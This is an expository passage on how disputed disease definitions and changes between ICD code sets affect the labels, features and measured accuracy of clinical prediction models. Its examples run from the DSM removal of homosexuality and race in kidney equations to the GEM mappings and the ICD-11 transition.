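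Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who led the review, needed a general definition of mental disorder. He concluded that nearly all the other disorders regularly cause distress or impair social functioning, and that homosexuality in itself does not. Opponents forced a referendum, in which 58% of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the removal of homosexuality from the manual. Until 1987, the manual kept a narrower diagnosis, under two successive names, for people distressed by their same-sex attraction.

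Suppose someone had trained a model on US psychiatric records from 1970 to detect mental disorders. It would have learned to flag a contented gay man, and a test on held-out records from the same year would have counted this as correct.

Experts can also keep a category and change the kind of condition it describes. ICD-10 lists "transsexualism" among mental and behavioural disorders. In ICD-11, WHO replaced it with "gender incongruence" and moved it to a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. WHO kept a code so that people could still get care that requires one. In the United States, ICD-10-CM still has the equivalent F64 codes in its chapter on mental disorders. A phenotype rule that defines "any mental disorder" as any code from that chapter therefore counts transgender patients with these codes as cases, while the equivalent ICD-11 rule does not count patients coded with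 gender incongruence. Pathologists made a related change when they stopped calling some thyroid tumours cancer.

### What belongs in one group

From 1994 the DSM listed Asperger's disorder separately from autistic disorder, mainly for people with autistic traits but no delay in early language. In 2013, DSM-5 merged the two, together with some related diagnoses, into autism spectrum disorder. One reason was evidence that the subtype a child was diagnosed with depended heavily on which clinic the family went to. Some people who identified with the Asperger's label objected to losing it, and others feared losing services. Under DSM-5, clinicians should therefore give the new diagnosis to anyone with a well-established diagnosis of one of the merged disorders.

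The ICD-10-CM codes did not change to match DSM-5. ICD-10-CM still has F84.5 for Asperger's syndrome and F84.0 for autistic disorder, and clinicians who follow DSM-5 record autism spectrum disorder as F84.0. Similar patients may therefore receive different codes depending on whether their clinician uses the older label, and coding practice can shift from one code to the other without any code being added or deleted. A phenotype rule for autism that includes only F84.0 misses some of these patients, while a rule that includes both codes avoids that problem. A model trained to distinguish the two diagnoses has a more serious problem, because part of what it learns is which label each clinic preferred.

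### What the record stands in for

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial risk score, of a type that affects millions of people. Health systems use these scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illness. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, which seemed an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy because sick people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and the system spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

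The team also trained new models on the same records with different labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same disparity. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York State regulators asked UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

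The better label is still a stand-in. A count of chronic conditions relies on diagnosis codes, so it also misses illness in people who seldom see a doctor. The researchers could partly check for this by also looking for signs of uncontrolled illness.

### Whether race enters a formula

Laboratories seldom measure directly how fast a person's kidneys filter blood. They estimate the rate from creatinine, age and sex, and a result below 60 for more than three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. The standard US equation from 2009 also included race. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

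- 2009: 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black
- 2021: 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives about 62 if the laboratory has recorded him as Black and 54 if not. The 2021 equation gives 56 in both cases. A man recorded as Black with this result did not fall below the kidney disease cutoff of 60 until his laboratory switched to the 2021 equation.

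The 2009 equation included race because, in the data used to develop it, Black participants on average had faster filtration than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Critics replied that race is a social category that predicts little about any one person's body, and that the multiplier could delay a Black patient's diagnosis or placement on the transplant list. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the equation without race. US transplant authorities later required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back.

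Kidney function estimates still had errors after race was dropped from the equation. Compared with direct tests of filtration, the 2009 equation typically overestimated by about 4 units for Black participants and was almost exact for everyone else. The 2021 equation underestimates by about 4 units for Black participants and overestimates by about 4 for others. Someone had to decide which errors were more acceptable, because no equation based on creatinine alone was accurate for both groups. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the differences between the groups smaller. A model that learned kidney disease from these estimates also learned the errors of whichever equation the laboratory was using at the time of the test.

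### From a disputed category to a disputed accuracy figure

These cases support a general argument with two premises:

1. The target fixes what counts as an error.
2. The category behind the target contains a disputed judgment.
3. Therefore the model's measured accuracy holds only for someone who accepts one side of that judgment.

For any measure that compares predictions with labels, including AUROC, PPV and calibration, the target determines what counts as an error. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy, under which a model is perfectly accurate if and only if it reproduces every label in the test data. To avoid this limitation, a tester needs evidence other than more tests against the original label. Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost scores with signs of uncontrolled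 illness, and a clinical trial can measure whether patients do better when doctors use the model.

Each category has to be checked separately for disputed judgments. The definition of Down's syndrome is not disputed, because everyone who has it carries extra material from chromosome 21. Even where experts do disagree about a definition, the disagreement may not affect the labels of the patients in the data. The practical test is to apply the rival definition and count how many labels change.

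Apple's test of the hypertension alert on its watch shows how to find the disputed judgments inside a category. The watch does not measure blood pressure. A machine-learning model analyses 30 days of optical readings of blood flow at the wrist, and the watch notifies the wearer if the pattern suggests hypertension. Apple (2025) tested the model on 1,863 people with no earlier diagnosis, who also took their blood pressure at home twice a day with an arm cuff. Following the American definition, Apple counted anyone whose average reached 130/80 as having hypertension. It also published separate results for people whose average reached 135/85, the home reading that corresponds to 140/90 in a clinic. The averages of 304 people, or 16% of the participants, fell between the two thresholds. The same 340 alerts can therefore be scored against either threshold.

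| Measure | Hypertension from 130/80 | Hypertension from 140/90 (135/85 at home) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with hypertension | 585 of 1,863 (31%) | 281 of 1,863 (15%) |
| Alerts that were correct (PPV) | 241 of 340 (71%) | 151 of 340 (44%) |
| Cases that received an alert (sensitivity) | 241 of 585 (41%) | 151 of 281 (54%) |
| People without hypertension who received no alert (specificity) | 1,179 of 1,278 (92%) | 1,393 of 1,582 (88%) |

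Under the higher line the watch misses fewer cases, because the model detects severe hypertension more easily, but most of its alerts are wrong. These figures come from rescoring one finished product, and the right-hand column would look different if Apple had trained the model and set the alert level for 140/90 from the start. The PPVs also do not apply to every group of wearers. University of Utah Health (2026) reports that the chance of an alert being right depends on characteristics such as age, and hypertension becomes more common as people get older.

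The conclusion applies to the accuracy figure and does not show that Apple's engineers hold a view about the guidelines. Their wording of the result still matters, because a European cardiologist can accept that the watch alerts 41% of people whose home average is at least 130/80 but would not agree that it alerts 41% of people with hypertension. The argument also does not show how much the accuracy figure will change, and some changes to the sepsis rule barely affected it.

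### Real kinds, human classifications and useful tools

What an auditor should do about a disputed category depends partly on what disease categories are, and there are at least three views.

On the first view, diseases are real kinds that exist whether or not anyone has named them, and a category is correct when it matches one. Huntington's disease fits this well. Everyone who has it carries an overlong repeated stretch in one gene, and a laboratory can count the repeats. A realist would treat a dispute as a sign of missing knowledge and look for a better test to supply the labels. But even Huntington's has a grey zone, since 40 or more repeats cause the disease in a normal lifespan, while some people with 36 to 39 never develop it. If the European cardiologists are right that the risk from blood pressure is continuous, then blood pressure has no hidden boundary to discover.

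Rohlfsen and Parsons (2025), in *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism*, reject the assumption that diseases have essences. They think AI is pushing medicine towards nominalism, in which diagnoses come from changing patterns in data rather than from fixed categories. That may be true of systems that group similar patients without using labels, but a model trained on diagnosis codes learns the fixed categories and reproduces them.

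The second view is that diseases are human classifications. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star used the ICD as one of their main examples. They argued that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another, and that people stop noticing a classification once it is built into forms and routines. A hidden specification is an example of this. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike stones, respond to how others classify them. He called this a looping effect, because their behaviour changes and the category may then have to change too.

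Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, make a similar point by comparing the 1973 decision with the astronomers' 2006 vote on Pluto. Reclassifying Pluto does not change it, but being gay is a different experience in a society that regards it as a disorder. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a review of the history of these diagnoses, attributes the higher rates of distress among lesbian, gay and bisexual people to their minority status and to discrimination. Some of the distress that seemed to justify the diagnosis may therefore have come from the stigma that the diagnosis supported. This matters for a model because records from before and after a reclassification can describe people who behave differently and tell their doctors different things, even if every code is translated correctly.

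The third view is pragmatic and holds that a category need only serve a decision. Blood pressure supports this view well. In a commentary for European kidney specialists on the 2025 US guideline, Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) found that recent guidelines disagree about the word "hypertension" but mostly agree on who should receive drugs, and on a target below 130/80 for most patients. An international guideline on chronic kidney disease avoids the word when discussing treatment. A pragmatist auditing the watch would ask what happens after an alert. If the wearer only buys a cuff and checks, an alert to someone at 132/78 does little harm, whatever the guideline calls that reading.

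The agreement is not complete, however. Under the American guideline, drugs are reasonable for people at lower risk with a systolic pressure in the 130s if changes in diet and exercise fail, while the European ones reserve drugs at that level for people at high risk. Kanbay and colleagues also complain that without a common definition it is hard to tell which patients a trial's results apply to. A category can also serve a mistaken decision, as the 1968 diagnosis of homosexuality did for psychiatrists who offered to cure it. And a measure that suits one purpose may not suit another. Predicted cost is useful to an insurer setting next year's budget but not to a nurse looking for the sickest patients.

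The pragmatic view gives people who build or buy models the most useful working rule, which is to write down the decision next to the target. It doesn't show whose interests the decision leaves out, so they also need Bowker and Star's question about silenced points of view.

### Disputed categories are not arbitrary

When experts disagree about where to draw a line, they usually disagree within a limited range set by evidence. The major guidelines are split on whether hypertension starts at 130 or 140, with 150 as a treatment threshold for older people, but none starts it at 180. An auditor therefore needs to test only the definitions that a serious body defends, and blood pressure has a handful of these.

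Evidence also influenced the psychiatrists. Zachar and Kendler list the evidence available to them, including Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour, Hooker's comparison and research showing that many societies did not prohibit homosexual behaviour. They conclude that removing the diagnosis was correct, and that it should never have been included, although politics played a part in the decision. Drescher mentions drapetomania, a 19th-century "disorder" of enslaved people who ran away. Unlike the decision to remove homosexuality, that category had no basis except the interests of the people who wrote it.

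A vote does not make a category arbitrary either. Opponents of the 1973 decision complained that a ballot cannot settle science, but they had asked for the ballot themselves. Members voted on whether to uphold the trustees' decision. Zachar and Kendler argue that scientists should leave a disagreement open where that is practical, and that otherwise a well-informed group should decide after wide consultation, by a process that others can see is fair. Psychiatrists often cannot wait, because patients arrive for treatment and insurers need codes.

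An auditor can examine whether a process was fair by checking who sat on the panel, what interests they declared, and who refused to take part. Accounts of the process sometimes conflict. Drescher writes that the association's committee on diagnoses accepted Spitzer's reasoning, while Zachar and Kendler write that he bypassed the committee because he expected it to refuse.

A developer can also often leave the disagreement unresolved. If the records contain blood pressure readings, the model can predict the reading, and each clinic can apply its own cutoff for hypertension. This doesn't work for a category such as autism, which isn't based on a single measurement.

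### Death as an outcome

Another response is to avoid disease categories and predict something nobody disputes, such as death. This removes the argument over who counts as a case, apart from details such as whether to include a death the week after discharge. It leaves another problem, which Tal illustrates with a 1995 project.

Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But a second algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the likely reason was that they knew asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used a model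 with this rule to decide on admissions would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

Nothing suggests that the deaths were miscounted. The doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, but the records showed who had died under the care they actually received. Tal calls this target specification bias, in which the labels measure something other than what decision makers mean by the target. He distinguishes it from label bias, in which the label is factually wrong, as when a biopsy misses a tumour, and from proxy bias, in which the label is a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost in place of illness. Better records can reduce label bias and proxy bias, but they cannot remove target specification bias, because nobody can record what would have happened under different care. With more patients from the same hospital, the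 model would only learn the same rule about asthma.

A defender of the model could say that machine learning predicts what happens, and that this model did so accurately. Tal replies that labels only stand in for what users want to know, so a good match with the labels can even be a sign of inaccuracy. His reply is convincing for treatment decisions, where the prediction will change the care, but weaker for uses that leave care unchanged. For example, a manager forecasting pneumonia deaths next winter under the hospital's usual practice should want asthma to lower the estimate.

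Tal proposes a remedy from the science of measurement. The second is officially defined by a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no laboratory has one. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and report the difference as part of the clock's uncertainty. Tal admits that comparable methods for machine learning are at an early stage. Statistical methods for estimating causal effects can help, but they depend on assumptions about why patients received the care they did. Someone must also decide what to hold equal, and patients, doctors and insurers may want different things.

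The specification sheet can at least show the gap between what a model predicts and what doctors want to know. For the pneumonia model, the sheet would list the predicted outcome as "death under the care the hospital gave" and, beside it, what the doctors wanted, "risk of death if sent home". A third entry would list known reasons the two might differ, starting with the intensive care given to asthma patients.

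## Translating data from one code set to another

A specification sheet from 2014 would list ICD-9-CM codes, but the record of a patient who first came to the hospital in 2016 has none. Anyone who wants to keep using the sheet, or a model built on it, has to translate either the old records forward into ICD-10-CM or each new record backward into ICD-9-CM. Both methods usually start from the same official mappings, and both can lose information.

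### The General Equivalence Mappings

CMS and the CDC developed the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) for the switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. NCHS's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) describes the two files for diagnoses. The forward file has an entry for every ICD-9-CM code and lists its plausible ICD-10-CM translations. The backward file does the same from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM. Translating a code with one file and then translating the result with the other may not return the original code.

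Each line of a file contains a source code, a target code and five digits. The first three digits are flags, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- The approximate flag is 1 if the two codes do not have the same meaning. Most lines have a 1 here.
- The no-map flag is 1 if the other code set has no acceptable translation.
- The combination flag is 1 if it takes two or more target codes together to express the source code.

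The last two digits matter only for combinations, where they show which codes belong together.

NCHS tells users to extract every line that starts with the code being translated, read the flags, and then choose the lines that suit their purpose. The files list possible translations without ranking them, and NCHS warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks". A team that needs exactly one target per code has to write its own rule, such as taking the closest description or the code that coders have used most often. Two teams with the same files can therefore produce different data, so the rule belongs on the specification sheet.

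The version of the mapping files should also be recorded. In the 2015 edition, CMS (2015) corrected a typographical error that had replaced a code for epilepsy that is "not intractable" with one for intractable epilepsy.

### An easy code and a tangled one

The ICD-9-CM code 576.2 means an obstruction of the bile duct. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, a guide from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), prints its line in the forward file, where codes have no decimal points:

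5762 K831 00000

The codes 576.2 and K83.1 both mean an obstruction of the bile duct. The approximate flag is 0, which means that the two codes cover the same conditions and that each translates only to the other. The backward file has the matching line, K831 5762 00000, so a record translated forward and then back is unchanged.

Eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that causes seizures, is much harder to translate. ICD-9-CM has the code 642.62 for a woman who had eclampsia, gave birth during this episode of care and had a complication afterwards. The table shows that code translated forward and then back.

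| Step | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start, ICD-9-CM | 642.62 | Eclampsia, delivered, with postpartum complication |
| Forward, ICD-10-CM | O15.2 | Eclampsia in the puerperium (the weeks after birth) |
| Back, first option | 642.44 | Mild or unspecified pre-eclampsia, postpartum |
| Back, second option | 642.64 | Eclampsia, postpartum |
| Back, third option | 642.72 | Pre-eclampsia or eclampsia on top of earlier high blood pressure, delivered, with postpartum complication |
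| Back, fourth option | 642.74 | The same on top of earlier high blood pressure, postpartum |

The original code is not among the four options, so a dataset translated to the other code set and back contains nobody with 642.62. If the program takes the first option, a woman who had seizures is recorded as having mild pre-eclampsia, a condition without seizures. A model trained to predict eclampsia would then learn from her record as a negative case.

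The trouble arises because ICD-9-CM classifies pregnancy conditions by whether the woman gave birth during the episode of care, while ICD-10-CM classifies them by the stage of pregnancy, and neither fact determines the other. HHS could have linked every code for a condition to every other, but it wrote rules to limit the number of options. Under those rules, O15.2 also seems to map back to 642.62, but the printed entry omits it.

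Other codes lose detail when they are translated backward and then forward again. S35.411A means a laceration of the right renal artery, which supplies the right kidney. The backward file turns it into 902.41, "injury to renal artery", and the forward file turns that into S35.403A, an unspecified injury of an unspecified renal artery, so the side and the type of wound are lost. HHS follows a principle from NLM that a mapping can go from the specific to the general but cannot add detail that the original lacked.

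The forward file maps 902.41 only to S35.403A, so a phenotype rule converted with that file alone will miss patients whose coders knew which kidney was hurt and entered a more specific code. Reverse lookup, as NCHS calls it, searches the backward file for every ICD-10-CM code that leads to 902.41, and it finds the codes for lacerations on both sides. A careful team searches in both directions and asks a clinician to check the combined list.

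### Codes with several translations or none

Translation can be ambiguous even for common conditions such as high cholesterol. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* gives the example of a routine visit that a doctor could once have coded as 272.4, "other and unspecified hyperlipidemia". ICD-10-CM has separate codes for "other" and "unspecified", and the old code doesn't show which one applied. In other cases, several old codes correspond to one new code. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for a first tuberculosis infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it. That distinction was deliberately dropped from ICD-10-CM, which has one code for primary respiratory tuberculosis.

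Some codes translate into a combination of codes. ICD-10-CM has a single code, R65.21, for severe sepsis with septic shock, which the backward file translates into two ICD-9-CM codes, 995.92 for severe sepsis and 785.52 for septic shock. If an old model has a separate weight for each of these, a program that keeps only the first line of the translation will omit the septic shock, and the risk estimate will probably be too low.

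Some ICD-10-CM codes have no equivalent in ICD-9-CM, such as those for a patient taking too little of a drug or having O positive blood. Codes with the same title can also cover different diseases. Both sets have a code called "other specified bacterial diseases", but only the ICD-10-CM code includes rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose, because ICD-9-CM gives that disease its own code.

Estimates of how many codes are easy to translate depend on the definition of easy. Ellis and colleagues cite a figure of only 5% for ICD-9-CM codes that map one-to-one. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* counts 10,741 ICD-9-CM codes with a single ICD-10-CM translation and 5,297 with several, so about 67% look simple. The second count covers only the forward direction, from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, so it treats 902.41 as simple even though that code's single translation loses most of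 the patients. A vendor who says that most codes map one-to-one should therefore specify the direction.

*A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes an analysis of 24,008 diagnoses that clinicians billed to Illinois Medicaid, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes, in which 36% of the mappings were convoluted. The problem was worse for patient safety indicators, which use codes to count complications in hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that, of 23 indicators examined by researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago, three had straightforward equivalents in ICD-10, 15 had convoluted ones and five had none. Anyone comparing a hospital's safety record before and after the switch could therefore do so directly on only three indicators.

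### Grouping codes into broader categories

A developer can avoid much of this by grouping codes. A grouping system assigns every code of both sets to one of a few hundred categories or fewer, and the model sees only the category. If left and right renal arteries belong to the same category, losing the side does no harm. Ellis and colleagues tested three systems in wide use:

- WHO's chapters sort diseases into very broad classes, such as diseases of the circulatory system.
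- The condition categories of HHS help to set payments between health insurers.
- The Clinical Classification System of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency, serves researchers and insurers.

For each category, they calculated how many people per 10,000 had at least one diagnosis in it in each month from 2010 to 2017. They applied the 2017 category definitions to all eight years, so any jump had to come from the codes, how the definitions sorted the old and new codes, or the patients.

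| Grouping system | Categories | Jumped or fell by at least 20% at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 |
| HHS condition categories | 127 | 20 (15.7%) |
| AHRQ categories | 282 | 46 (16.3%) |

The largest change the team examined closely was in heart attacks. The HHS category rose by 131.5%, from 0.88 people per 10,000 to about 2.0. HHS had started to include non-STEMI heart attacks, which lack one characteristic sign on a heart tracing, while AHRQ had always included them. AHRQ's rate was 1.97 per 10,000 just before the switch and barely changed. The neighbouring HHS category, for unstable angina and similar conditions, fell by 31.6% at the same time.

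Diabetes followed the same pattern. The HHS category for diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, mainly because ICD-10-CM has single codes for diabetes with high or low blood sugar and HHS counts these as complications. In ICD-9-CM, a coder would have entered the diabetes and the blood sugar problem separately, and the patient might have counted as uncomplicated. Diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. The complicated category gained about 25 people per 10,000 and the uncomplicated category lost about 22, so most of the new complicated cases appear to be people who changed category. If a model has a column for complicated diabetes, nearly twice as many patients would have a 1 in it after the switch to ICD-10-CM.

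The HHS rate for pregnancies that ended with complications fell by 54.5%, partly because HHS no longer counted a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean as a complication. AHRQ kept its categories and added the new obstetric codes to them. One of its pregnancy categories rose by 66.6% and another fell by 58.8%.

Many conditions stayed stable. Congestive heart failure and pregnancies with no or minor complications hardly changed in either detailed system. Broad chapters were the most stable, but a label such as "a disease of the circulatory system" gives a model little information about a patient.

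Older patients showed smaller jumps. *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers* (Mainor, Morden and colleagues, 2018) compared diagnoses on all Medicare hospital stays in the last quarter of 2015 with those in the same quarter of 2014. Under Medicare's own definitions, stays with chronic lung disease rose 3.2%, stays with depression fell 1.8%, and heart attacks were stable. When the researchers used the GEMs to translate other standard disease lists, the changes beyond the usual yearly trend ranged from −8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to +10.9% for psychoses. A careful translation by Canadian researchers, using both software and clinical judgement, still left dementia up by 8.5 percentage points. The heart attack figures from these two studies don't conflict, because the definitions differ.

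### Differences between sites and a slow learning curve

National figures can hide what happened at a single hospital. A research team looked for sudden changes in coding in records from the 171 medical centres of the Veterans Affairs (VA) system, which treats former members of the US military. The team merged the forward and backward GEMs and put all codes connected by any chain of translations into one cluster. This keeps 576.2 and K83.1 as a pair, but it puts the eclampsia codes in a larger cluster with some pre-eclampsia codes. The researchers then selected the most-used clusters and could test 687 of them.

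For each cluster, they trained a neural network on weekly counts from 2001 to September 2015, together with 860 other series such as laboratory tests, filled prescriptions and visits. The network then predicted how often the codes should appear after the switch. If the official mapping captured what coders did, the new codes in a cluster would take over from the old ones. In the first week, 323 of the 687 clusters (47%) missed the prediction by more than four times the usual error. Over the following year the median miss was 3.94 times the usual error, so the disturbance lasted beyond the first week. For a common condition with steady counts, a miss of that size can still be a modest percentage. The sites also differed widely from each other. Differences in how common a disease was locally can't explain this, because the team compared each site with its own past.

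Coders also needed time to learn the new codes. Ellis and colleagues found that many specific codes, including new ones for pre-eclampsia, were rare in 2015 and 2016 and became common only in 2017. Recorded diabetes with complications kept rising after the initial jump, partly because coders increasingly used codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals, which ICD-9-CM did not have. Portugal began the same move in 2016. In *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, Portuguese coders recalled a temporary drop in quality while they adapted. A team that retrains a model on a year of data collected after a switch may therefore be using records from coders who were still learning the system.

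### Telling a real change in disease from an artefact

If recorded cases of a disease rise after October 2015, the disease may have become more common, or the new codes may have changed which cases are counted. Comparing the averages before and after the switch cannot separate these explanations. For example, suppose a condition starts at 50 cases per 10,000 in October 2013 and grows by 0.5 every month. The average is about 56 in the two years before the switch and about 68 in the two years after, a rise of more than 20%, even though the switch had no effect.

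An interrupted time series handles this by fitting a line with a possible break at a known date:

rate = a + b·t + c·P + d·P·(t − s) + seasonal terms

Here t is time, s is the date of the switch, and P is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The trend before the switch is b, the jump at the switch is c, and the change in slope afterwards is d. In the invented example, b is 0.5 and both c and d are zero. Diseases rarely become much more common overnight, so a large c suggests an artefact of the coding change. A nonzero d is harder to interpret, since both a learning curve and a real epidemic can produce one.

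*Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US* (Hirai, Owens and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to about 6 million hospital births from 2012 to 2019. It tracked 20 indicators of severe maternal morbidity, which means life-threatening complications around birth. The table gives rates for five of the indicators, in cases per 10,000 births.

| Indicator | Mapping | 2012 | 2015 (to September) | 2016 | 2019 | Jump at the switch (95% interval) |
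|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | Many to one | 6.4 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 15.3 | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.1) |
| Sepsis | One to many | 4.4 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.3) |
| Hysterectomy | Many to many | 9.6 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.5 | −0.3 (−1.5 to 0.9) |
| Eclampsia | One to many | 6.9 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 (3.4 to 5.3) |
| Disseminated intravascular coagulation | One to many | 31.3 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 21.2 | −7.9 (−10.2 to −5.6) |

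Kidney failure more than doubled but did not jump at the switch, so the new codes do not explain the rise, though a gradual change in coding practice might. Eclampsia rose sharply in 2016 and was back at its old level by 2019, which looks much more like coders getting used to the new codes than a real rise in cases. Disseminated intravascular coagulation, a disorder in which blood clots form throughout the body, fell at the switch and stayed low. The decline was associated with the switch in 17 of the 24 states where it occurred. Mapping type was a poor predictor of which indicators would jump. Hysterectomy, which has a many-to-many mapping, stayed steady, while two of the three one-to-many indicators in the table moved sharply.

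The method still cannot rule out the effect of some other event on the same date. To check for one, Hirai and colleagues used death in hospital as a control outcome, because it should respond to a real change in patients' health but does not depend on codes. It changed by 1.5 per 100,000 births at the switch, with an interval from −0.9 to 3.9, so they found no sign that births had suddenly become more dangerous. The control is weak because so few women die that a moderate change could go unnoticed. Laboratory results and prescriptions are more plentiful, and the VA network relied on them for the same reason.

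Reading the individual codes can also reveal errors in a translated definition. Mainor and colleagues found a 20% jump in asthma among Medicare stays, and their clinicians traced it to three codes in the new asthma definition that belonged to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without those codes the jump disappeared, and Medicare's data warehouse removed them from its own definition in November 2017. Similarly, a 2021 analysis had reported a significant fall in overall severe maternal morbidity at the switch to ICD-10. Hirai and colleagues translated the code list in both directions, added 23 ICD-9-CM codes and 83 ICD-10 codes that earlier lists had missed, and dropped some that did not fit. Over the same years, 2012 to 2017, they estimated no change at the switch.

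These checks apply to a time series of recorded disease. Finding out whether a model's predictions are still accurate requires separate tests on the model itself.

### What the move to ICD-11 is likely to do

*Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* mapped 29,172 ICD-10-CM codes to ICD-11. Of these, 24,792 (85%) had a single translation, 3,453 (12%) had several, and 927 (3%) had none. This translation looks easier than the previous one, but the same caution applies because the figures cover only the direction from ICD-10-CM to ICD-11.

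ICD-11 also has coders build a detailed diagnosis by joining codes into a cluster, a method called postcoordination. For cancer of the left breast, WHO's coding tool returns 2C6Z&XK8G, where XK8G specifies the left side. A training table with one column per code would have to split the cluster, and XK8G means nothing on its own. Similarly, the ICD-10-CM code E13.620, for a less common type of diabetes with a skin complication, becomes 5A13 for the diabetes and EB90.0 for the skin lesions. A program that keeps only the first code turns a complicated case into an uncomplicated one, whereas in 2015 many patients' cases changed from uncomplicated to complicated.

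Such clusters will be common in some specialties. In the Chinese version of ICD-10, 2,164 of 3,576 tumour codes (60.5%) need postcoordination in ICD-11, mostly to give the exact site in the body, according to *Improvements in Neoplasm Classification in the International Classification of Diseases, Eleventh Revision*. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, a report on China's national pilot, raises the concern that building clusters by hand will slow coders down. If coders leave out the optional parts to save time, the level of detail will vary between hospitals.

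Field tests are a better guide than counts of mappings to what coders will do. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* compared the main condition in 2,018 cases coded in both Canada's version of ICD-10 and a 2018 test version of ICD-11. The two matched completely in 69.5% of cases, partly in 16.8%, and not at all in 13.7%. In a partial match, one system might record a stone in the ureter and the other a stone in the kidney. Some mismatches probably reflect ordinary disagreement between coders, and WHO has revised ICD-11 since. Even so, a team should expect more disruption than the 3% of codes without a translation suggests. Nobody can yet say which categories will change sharply, because that depends on grouping decisions that haven't been made and coding habits that haven't formed.

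France is collecting evidence that the United States lacked in 2015. In 2025 its hospital data agency invited ten large university hospitals to code about 10,000 stays in both ICD-10 and ICD-11, and further pilots are planned for 2026 and 2027 (Boussat, Jakob and colleagues, *Strategic pathways to International Classification of Diseases, 11th Revision, adoption*, 2025). Developers can compare the two sets of codes for the same stay to measure directly how a feature or label would change.

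### Where adoption stands in late 2026

Most countries have not finished moving to ICD-11. In 2026 WHO still gave the May 2024 total of 132 adopters, which includes countries that had only begun translation or pilots. Malaysia completed its transition in 2025. *ICD-11 and diabetes* reports that Brazil aims for nationwide use by 2027, Japan plans to code deaths with ICD-11 from 2027, and Korea plans a pilot in 2028 and full adoption by 2031. Korea's 2025 field trial ran into significant coding problems. Australia's target is also 2031, and a decision in principle is due around the end of 2026.

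Germany has not set a date for introducing ICD-11. Stausberg, Bartkowski and colleagues (2026), in *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany*, argue that the country could switch within five years and that waiting is a problem because WHO no longer maintains ICD-10. On 2 December 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026) reported that the switch was still not in sight.

The official US advisory group on ICD-11 stopped work around 16 January 2025, before the government gave notice that it intended to leave WHO, according to the correction notice *Retraction and replacement of: Strategic pathways* (2025). US hospitals still use ICD-10-CM, which is updated yearly. A company that sells one model in several countries can therefore expect to receive both ICD-10 and ICD-11 codes into the 2030s.

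## Testing whether a model survives a change of codes

A hospital can switch to a new code set overnight while a model in its software still checks for the old codes. Suppose a model's diabetes input checks for category 250, the ICD-9-CM category for diabetes. No new record contains that code after 1 October 2015, so the input is 0 for every patient whose records begin after that date. The software reports no error because 0 is a valid value, meaning the patient does not have diabetes.

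### What a missing code does to a prediction

Take a logistic regression that predicts hospital admission. It adds up the patient's weights to get the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of admission divided by the chance of no admission, and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

If a model has baseline log-odds of −2 and a weight of 0.8 for diabetes, a diabetic patient with no other risk factors has log-odds of −1.2 and a predicted risk of 23%. When the diabetes input falls to 0, the log-odds return to −2 and the predicted risk falls to 12%, although the patient is as ill as before.

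The error grows with the number of coded illnesses, so it is largest for the patients who most need a high score. If heart failure has a weight of 0.6 and kidney disease 0.5, a patient with all three conditions has log-odds of −0.1 and a predicted risk of 48%. Without the codes, the predicted risk falls to 12%, the same as for someone with no recorded illness.

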